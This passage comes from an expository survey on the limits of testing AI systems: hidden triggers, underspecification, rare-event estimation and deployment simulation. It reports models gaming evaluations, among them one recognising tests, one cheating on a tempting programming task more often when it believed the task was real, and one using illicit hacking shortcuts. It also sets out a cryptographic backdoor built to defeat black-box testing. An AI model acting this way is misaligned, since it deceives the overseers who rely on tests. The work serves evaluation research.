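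Their recommendations draw on more than one of the positions above. Like Cherep and colleagues, they want tests in more realistic settings, including the tools and memory that a model has in actual use. Like Casper and colleagues, they want evidence from inside the model and from the developer's records. How much each kind of evidence can contribute depends on four questions:

- Do the cases that people test resemble the cases that the system meets in use?
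- Can people estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test?
- Can a proof about a neural network cover every input?
- Does reading a network's internals find faults that tests miss?

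## When the tested cases differ from the cases met in use

A sample of tests supports a claim only about the mix of cases it came from. HMRC's software for capital gains tax would fail more often for an accountant whose clients had sold shares than for taxpayers in general. The mix can also change over time. A helpdesk program that often fails on questions in languages other than English will fail more often after its owner expands abroad, even though the program is unchanged.

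This kind of drift is fairly easy to deal with. Testers who have kept separate results for each language can recalculate the average when the shares change, as long as they notice the change and have tested enough questions in each language.

It is harder if some condition makes the system fail, and that condition is rare in tests but common in use. If it appears in one test in 10,000, the chance that 5,000 tests all miss it is

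$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

Suppose a condition appears in one random test in 10,000 but in one use in ten, and always causes a failure. If nothing else makes the system fail, it has a 61% chance of passing 5,000 random tests, even though it will fail in 10% of uses. The usual calculation from those clean tests would put the failure rate below 6 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which is too low by a factor of more than 160. Reweighting the test results to match the conditions of use would not help, because the tests contain no results for this condition. Testers would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, although someone who already suspected the condition would need only one test.

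A system may also respond to the test itself. Language models can often distinguish a made-up scenario from a real request, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. More tests of the same kind then help little, because they contain the same signs.

### Theorems about hidden conditions

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, sets out a model of the second problem and derives limits on what testers can learn. The system's output is

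$$f(x) = g(x, z(x)),$$

where $z(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the hidden condition, or trigger, and 0 if it does not. The tester sees inputs and outputs but not $z$. The trigger appears in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of tests and at least a share $\delta$ of uses, and on all other inputs the system behaves exactly like a safe one. $L$ is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. In the example above $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 1.

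The first theorem concerns a tester who draws $m$ random inputs from the test mix and then estimates the loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error will be at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for either the safe system or the one with the trigger. As long as no test contains the trigger, the two systems give the same outputs, so the tester has to report the same figure for both. With 5,000 tests, the theorem gives an error of at least 1.5 percentage points. A direct calculation for this example gives more. The tester's best policy after a clean record is to report a failure rate of about 3.8%, which is wrong by 3.8 points if the system is safe, and by the same amount on average if it is not.

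The second theorem allows the tester to choose each input in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava makes this freedom useless by scattering the trigger over the input space at random, so that every input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of containing it. The error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon),$$

which is only about 1 in 80,000 in the example. The bound is so small because a trigger scattered in this way is, on average, as rare in use as it is in tests, as Srivastava points out. This theorem therefore says nothing about failures that are rare in tests and common in use. It adds little to the familiar point that a clean run cannot rule out a failure much rarer than one in the number of tests.

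Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap against a tester who can choose inputs. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair $(x, \pi)$, and the system misbehaves only if $f_s(\pi) = x$, where $f_s$ is such a function. Random pairs of 128-bit numbers would satisfy this about once in $10^{38}$ tries. Someone with the key can work out the matching $\pi$ for any $x$ and so make the system misbehave every time. If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, no tester without the key can tell this system from a safe one in a practical amount of time.

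The result also requires that the tester cannot compute $f_s$. A tester who could compute it would pick a $\pi$, work out $x$ and try the pair. Someone who found the function in the system's weights could do the same, so inspecting the internals might defeat the trick. But a single recorded input from actual use would also defeat it, since every such input contains the trigger.

The last theorem gives the tester a probe that reads from the system's internals whether the trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is there and when it is not, then by Srivastava's formula about 1.5 million inputs from actual use and as many from the tests are enough to estimate the loss in use to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The comparison with black-box testing is unfair, because black-box testers get no inputs from actual use in the other theorems.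 With about 18,000 such inputs, they could reach the same accuracy by running the system and counting the failures. The proof also treats the average loss on the inputs the probe flags as if the probe had flagged every input in the sample. A probe might still help by revealing what the trigger is, but the theorem does not cover that.

Srivastava's first theorem fairly describes a tester's position when conditions have some pattern but nobody has thought of them. Srivastava's own examples, a chatbot tested on few abusive messages and a self-driving car tested in little snow, fit less well. Testers can think of both conditions and try them on purpose, and then the limit on random sampling no longer applies. The cryptographic result requires somebody to plant a trigger and later supply the matching inputs, so it is about sabotage more than accidents. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems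 concern worst cases and do not show that trained models usually have such triggers.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

A training procedure can produce many different networks that do equally well on the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and studied how the networks differ under new conditions. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the starting weights. They also repeated the last stage of training for a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times in the same way. They then tested all the networks on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average percentage of correct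 answers, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks differed 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test. Their standard scores did not reliably indicate which would do best on the altered pictures. On average, a pair of these networks disagreed on 16% of the standard pictures and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

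The differences in how the networks fail distinguish this problem from the more familiar one of a misleading pattern in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, any network trained on those pictures would be expected to use the marks and to fail in the same way without them. When networks fail in different ways, the training data cannot have determined which rule they would learn.

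The same thing happened with systems meant for practical use. Ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence from a skin-disease classifier was weaker. Its versions seemed to vary systematically on one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues called these results exploratory.

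They also trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting systems had nearly equal scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for reliance on gender stereotypes, the researchers had each system compare sentences about people in various professions, such as doctors, with the same sentences about a man or a woman. They then measured how closely each system's associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some systems relied on gender much more than others that scored about as well on the test.

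All these networks are small by present standards, and their exact figures are a poor guide to today's language models. But BiT, which was larger than ResNet-50 and had far more training data, did better on every kind of altered picture, and its copies still differed from one another. A retrained system with the same test score may therefore behave differently under new conditions, so developers have to repeat the tests under those conditions for each version.

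### Models that recognise a test

Language models complicate testing in a way that image classifiers did not, because they can recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, even when the model is wrong about being tested. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

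In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can distinguish tests from actual use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of actual use, and asked each model questions such as whether the person or program making the request had a real need for the answer. From the replies they calculated the chance that a model would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

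Such measurements depend on which models wrote the transcripts. Those written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, so a comparison can go wrong if different models wrote the tests and the real exchanges. The measurements also depend on the questions, since questions that worked well with one model worked badly with others. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the questions bring out a model's full ability and that it answers honestly, and nobody has checked either assumption.

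Models can also show signs of recognising tests without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3, during training meant only to improve its abilities, began to reason about how it would be graded. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

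The newest figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internals to examine transcripts of automated audits, and counted those in which awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

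A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model takes to be tests, and $b$ the share of real uses that it takes to be tests. Let $r_1$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $r_0$ its failure rate when it does not. If nothing else affects these rates, then

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (a - b)(r_0 - r_1).$$

Test results can be accurate even if the model recognises every test, provided $r_0$ and $r_1$ are equal. Most reports give the share of recognised tests, but readers also need to know how much $r_0$ and $r_1$ differ.

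The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether telling two Anthropic models that they were in a test changed how often they cheated on a programming task designed to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model cheated 7% of the time when it suspected a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and it suspected a test in 80% of tests and 10% of real uses, it would cheat in about 12% of tests and 31% of real uses. The size of the effect is uncertain, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the sentence that seemed the most telling. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the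 sentence.

A larger experiment found that the effect varies greatly between models. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes how researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, the models followed the rule more often, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

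Models can also do worse in tests than in use. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study of six OpenAI models, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in the records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Mentions of being in a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of the real cases.

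Success seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, the rate was 23%, probably because a warning then looked like one of the planted instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so part of the gap may come from differences between the cases. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that a model that notices a test will look safer than it is.

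A test that finds no misbehaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI put an illicit shortcut into some difficult hacking problems. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut most of the time, but GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI therefore cannot treat every run as evidence about a model that believed the task was real, although this does not show that Astra would take such shortcuts in real work.

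These results also suggest how far the idea of a hidden trigger applies when the trigger is the model's belief that it is in real use. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, recognised conventional tests 99.72% of the time. If so, it would mistake about 14 out of 5,000 tests for real use. A model that misbehaved whenever it thought it was in real use would almost certainly misbehave in at least one of those 5,000 tests. But if it misbehaved in only one in a thousand of the cases it believed to be real, 14 such tests would be far too few to reliably reveal the problem.

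### Suppressing the recognition

Telling a model that it is being tested shows how it responds to that statement. Researchers who can change the model's activations can instead try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, then observe how it behaves.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, called steering. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt reads "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted the second set from the first. Averaging these differences gives a direction $\hat{v}$, a list of numbers that points from "test" towards "real use". While the model writes its answer, the researchers replace its activations $h$ at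 a chosen layer by

$$h + \alpha\, m\, \hat{v},$$

where $m$ is the typical size of the activations there and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards treating the situation as real, and a negative one towards treating it as a test.

Anthropic has used experiments of this kind since at least the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which covers scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and longer automated audits. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. He agreed that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports an increase chiefly in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. In its card for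 Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internals largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

The direction of these results suggests that Anthropic's ordinary tests made the models look somewhat better than they were, which is worrying. How much better is harder to work out, because the procedure assumes that $\hat{v}$ represents the recognition of a test and little else. The model may distinguish real users from evaluators in other ways too, such as by how much harm a bad answer could do. If steering also makes the model less cautious in general, misbehaviour will rise whether or not the model had recognised the test.

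In Heidari and colleagues' results for six models with public weights, the direction separated test questions from real conversations better than chance in every model, at least in some layers. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. A model's silence about a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not recognised one, and researchers cannot reliably predict from the internal signal what the model will do.

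Steering did have an effect on the four models Heidari and colleagues tried it on. Steering towards "test" raised their score for mentioning a test by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way, as Anthropic did, could hardly lower the score, because the models had rarely mentioned a test to begin with. Strong steering also damaged the answers, and one model sometimes returned nothing. Weak steering may therefore leave some recognition of the test in place, but if the steering is strong, any change in behaviour may be due to damage. Comparing the result with equally strong steering in a random direction would help to distinguish this damage from the effect of reduced recognition.

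### Realistic tests, monitoring and staged release

Those who favour behavioural tests can answer that testers should use representative cases, which they can get without looking inside the model. One of Srivastava's own results supports them. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most $\tau$ between testing and use, the failure rate also differs by at most $\tau$. In the example of the rare trigger, $\tau$ is at least 0.0999, almost exactly the failure rate that the tests missed.

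OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation to bring tests closer to actual use. Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove private details, delete a reply and let the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper by Marcus Williams and ten co-authors, compares the method's forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by more than half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases out of 13. Forecasts based on prompts designed to be difficult were right in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but most safety tests lack such a direct check against actual use.

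The simulation also seems to avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% of real conversations it misclassified. According to OpenAI, developers can also cover more kinds of misbehaviour by simulating more conversations instead of writing new tests by hand.

The simulations may not be fully realistic. Li and colleagues found that replacing a model's last few replies did not remove the traces of its style, and that these traces affected whether other models classified a conversation as a test. OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that a model may detect inconsistencies when the simulation makes up the responses of tools such as a web browser. This matters most for agents, which use tools constantly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks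 set by its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Users outside the company may set different tasks.

Past conversations also cannot include uses that people will invent only once they have the new model. Few outsiders can run the most realistic version of the method, because developers keep their users' conversations private. OpenAI has therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and Williams and colleagues report that such data still gave useful information about misbehaviour in use.

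Monitoring a system after release removes the difference between test and use, since every case is a real one. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to know how models behave in far more situations than it could test. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the company combines fixed tests, monitoring, and AI agents that search for failures. The agents can find problems that rarely appear in ordinary use, but their results do not show how often those problems occur.

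Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, but releasing the system in stages limits the damage. The trigger that 5,000 tests would probably miss, but that appears in one use in ten, has a 96% chance of appearing within the first 30 real uses. A small trial would reveal it quickly if somebody recognises the failure and the first users resemble the later ones. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's model of that name, reports that the company relied partly on an internal trial. Its employees are not typical users.

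Some functions may be too dangerous for even a small public trial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked and planned to open them later to users it trusts, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This limits the harm a first failure can do, but while those abilities are blocked, monitoring the public version provides no evidence about how people would use them.

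## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A staged release limits the damage from a failure that appears within the first few hundred uses, but a failure that appears once in a million uses will probably not show up during the trial. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, such a failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

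A test with no failures cannot distinguish a failure rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Researchers have developed four methods for estimating such low rates, called rare-event estimation methods. All four use information that a pass/fail record omits, such as how close each run came to failing.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, called the proposal, and then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in actual use and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal, then the failure probability is

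$$\sum_{x \text{ fails}} p(x) = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} q(x) \cdot \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal, with each failure counted as its weight, $p(x)/q(x)$, and each pass as zero.

Suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$. The testers find a proposal under which one draw in ten fails, and each failure has a weight of $10^{-5}$. The average is then $0.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the true rate. In 1,000 draws they will see about 100 failures, give or take 10, so their estimate will have a relative error of about 10%. Plain sampling also needs about 100 failures for that accuracy, which takes about $10^8$ draws.

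However, the estimate leaves out failures on inputs that the proposal never produces. Suppose the same system also fails on a second kind of input that has a total probability of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in use but that the proposal never produces. The true failure rate is now $4 \times 10^{-6}$, but the testers still get about $10^{-6}$ with an apparent error of 10%, and their results show no sign of the missing failures.

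The estimate will still usually be wrong if the proposal produces the second kind very rarely, say once in a million draws. Each such failure then has a weight of 3. Of every 1,000 tests with 1,000 draws each, about 999 will contain no such failure and give an estimate four times too low. The remaining test will give about 0.003, roughly 750 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates are correct on average, but testers usually run only one test.

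Liu and colleagues showed how this can happen when the definition of failure changes. They used a small language model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores the stories for toxicity. With two existing methods, they learned proposals for sampling stories that score at least 5, and both methods estimated the rate of such stories to within 8%. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, both estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

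### How well it works on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from activations. They used three language models, tiny by present standards, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to one particular next token, which is harmless but easy to define exactly.

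To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always find nothing.

One of the two importance samplers uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's score, then samples helpful tokens more often, choosing the token at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

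Their main alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any failing input. In its last step, the model computes the scores of all the tokens from a list of 512 activations. The researchers recorded this list for 65,536 inputs and split each list into two parts, the first lying along a direction important for the target token. They then combined each first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and calculated what share would produce the target.

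Suppose the target appears only if both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 runs. The recorded runs will include about 66 unusual examples of each part, but probably no run in which both are unusual. Recombining the parts gives about 4,300 lists in which both are unusual, or one in a million. This estimate is right if the two parts vary independently, but too low if they tend to be unusual together.

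The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the mean squared errors Wu and Hilton report for the logarithm of the rate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score differences | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
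| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, and its random-walk version had the advantage on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. An error of a factor of five is still large, although the true rates themselves vary by a factor of 10,000. Importance sampling also takes more computation, since it needs new runs for every target, whereas the recombination method can use one set of recorded activations for all 256. With a much larger budget, the recombination method improved for a while but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling, because the two parts it recombines are not really independent.

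These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the error measures cannot handle, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown rate would have no true rates to fit the formula to.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. The tester needs a score $s$ that shows how close a sample is to failing, and a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, of which the last is failure. The probability of failure is then the product

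$$P(s \geq L_1) \times P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}).$$

The tester draws a set of samples, discards those below the first level and copies the rest. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ, and repeats the process at the next level.

Six stages are enough to estimate a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ if one sample in ten gets through each stage. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the relative error is about 10% for the fraction estimated at each stage and 23% for the product of the six fractions. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million draws to match that 23% error. In practice, copies of the same sample remain alike for some time, so the error is larger.

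Splitting works only if failures have near misses. The sabotaged multiplication program is wrong for only one pair of numbers and exactly right for all others, even those close to that pair, so a score based on its outputs would be the same for all the correct answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same three models and the same kind of target token. Small changes to a sentence are hard to make, so they changed the model's final activations instead. They scored activations by how far the target token led the best other token, with a negative score if it trailed. At each stage they kept the highest-scoring activations, copied them and moved the copies at random. The moves favoured activations that were common under a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activations, which discouraged the search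 from drifting towards values that no text would produce.

They also compared the methods without first adjusting the estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The estimates from splitting were closest to the true rates on average, but varied more from token to token.

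The best method therefore depends on how harmful overestimates and underestimates are. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two roughly equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better, because it usually overestimates. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer overestimates, but a method that usually overestimates on three small models may not do so on a large one.

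Splitting needs no gradients through the whole model, but it is slower than recombination because it requires many small calculations that must run one after another. Its accuracy depends on the fitted distribution. In preliminary trials, an ordinary bell curve, which makes extreme activations too rare, typically gave about five times the error of a heavier-tailed curve. The search may also find some activations that no possible input could produce.

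The true rates in this benchmark are uncertain too. A token with a rate of $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 48%. Checking an estimate of $10^{-12}$ to the same accuracy would take a thousand times as many runs.

### Splitting while the model writes

Liu and colleagues applied a related method, weighted ensemble sampling, to whole responses. They fixed the prompt and estimated how often the model's random choices lead to a bad response. The model begins many responses, and at intervals the algorithm sorts the unfinished ones into groups. It copies responses in small groups that seem more likely to lead to a bad response and drops some from large, ordinary groups, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total stays the same.

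Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.001. If 990 look harmless and 10 look ominous, the algorithm might continue with 500 of each. The harmless ones would then have a weight of 0.00198 each, and the ominous ones 0.00002. If 50 of the ominous stories turn out toxic and no others do, the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.00002$, or one in 1,000. The average over many repetitions is correct however the algorithm groups the stories, but grouping them well reduces the variation between repetitions.

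A toxicity classifier's score is not very informative for the first few words of a story. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped early fragments by how similar the model's internal activations were, since these may already contain information about how the story will continue. Later in the story, they switched to the classifier's score.

They tried this on a story model with 33 million weights and a prompt for which about one story in 80,000 was toxic. Each run used 14,336 stories. Over 40 runs, the average estimates from the three versions they highlight were within 1% to 4% of the rate from a plain sample of about a million stories. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plain sample contained only about 13 toxic stories and its rate could easily be wrong by a quarter. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the rate itself. The best version was as precise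 as a plain sample about twice its size, while one that used the classifier's score throughout was only as precise as a plain sample less than half its size.

The method did have a clear advantage when the definition of toxicity changed. Since all the stories came from the original model, the researchers could reuse them with the lower threshold, and the estimates from the versions of the method that used activations were still within about 2% of the reference rate.

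The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on prompts designed to get harmful answers. With 1,024 responses per run, their average estimate was 14% too low for a disinformation prompt and 26% too high for one about illegal goods. Both estimates were more accurate than those from the two methods with learned proposals. But the model gave a harmful answer to the disinformation prompt about 2.6% of the time, so plain sampling would have found about 27 failures in 1,024 responses, and its estimates would have varied between runs about as much as the new method's. On the illegal goods prompt, where the rate was 0.25%, the new method's estimates varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would have, though that comparison is based on only five runs.

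### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures across many more queries than they had tested. A language model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. This probability measures how close the model came to complying even when it refused, which a single response doesn't show.

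Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of $10^{-1}$, or about one failure in ten attempts. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain no failure, even with this level of risk forecast for 100,000.

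The method draws this curve through the tail of the sample. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, it assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c + d \log n,$$

and estimates the constants $c$ and $d$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave for many common distributions.

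The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst one. If a system receives queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - \prod (1 - p_i)$. For 100,000 queries with a probability of $10^{-5}$ each, this is 63%. The researchers also use their curve to forecast this combined risk.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, or a key word in it, rather than waiting for harmful answers to appear. This takes only one run per query and requires access to the model's output probabilities, but not to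 its weights.

In one study, researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 new queries was to elicit the behaviour being tested. They fitted a curve to only the riskiest test queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

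The method assumes that risk increases smoothly from ordinary queries to the most dangerous ones, and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. A hidden trigger of the kind Srivastava described would break the first assumption even if the second held. If no test query contains the trigger, an evaluator cannot learn what it does from the test's ten riskiest queries.

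### Computing a rate from the weights

The probability of a failure can sometimes be estimated even when no search could find an example of it. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling and splitting would fail. But someone who knows how the function scrambles its input can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output at $2^{-256}$.

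This is a simple case of a mechanistic estimate, which uses the system's structure instead of sampled runs. Recombining activations was a step in that direction, but it still needed runs to collect the activations. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no runs. (Hilton is an author of both papers, but the two Wus are different people.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to each sum. The method estimates the network's average output when its inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

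One neuron illustrates the first step. Suppose it computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and replaces negative results by zero, and suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the neuron's average output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99.$$

The weights alone give this answer exactly, whereas an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.03.

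In later layers the calculation becomes approximate, because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated with each other. The method, called cumulant propagation, describes them by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works through the network as follows:

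1. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it calculates the cumulants of the sums from those of the layer before.
3. At each fixed function, it approximates the function by a short series of polynomials and uses that to update the cumulants.
4. At the end, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

The method tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order $K$. This works well in wide networks because each sum combines many small, nearly unrelated terms, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n^K$.

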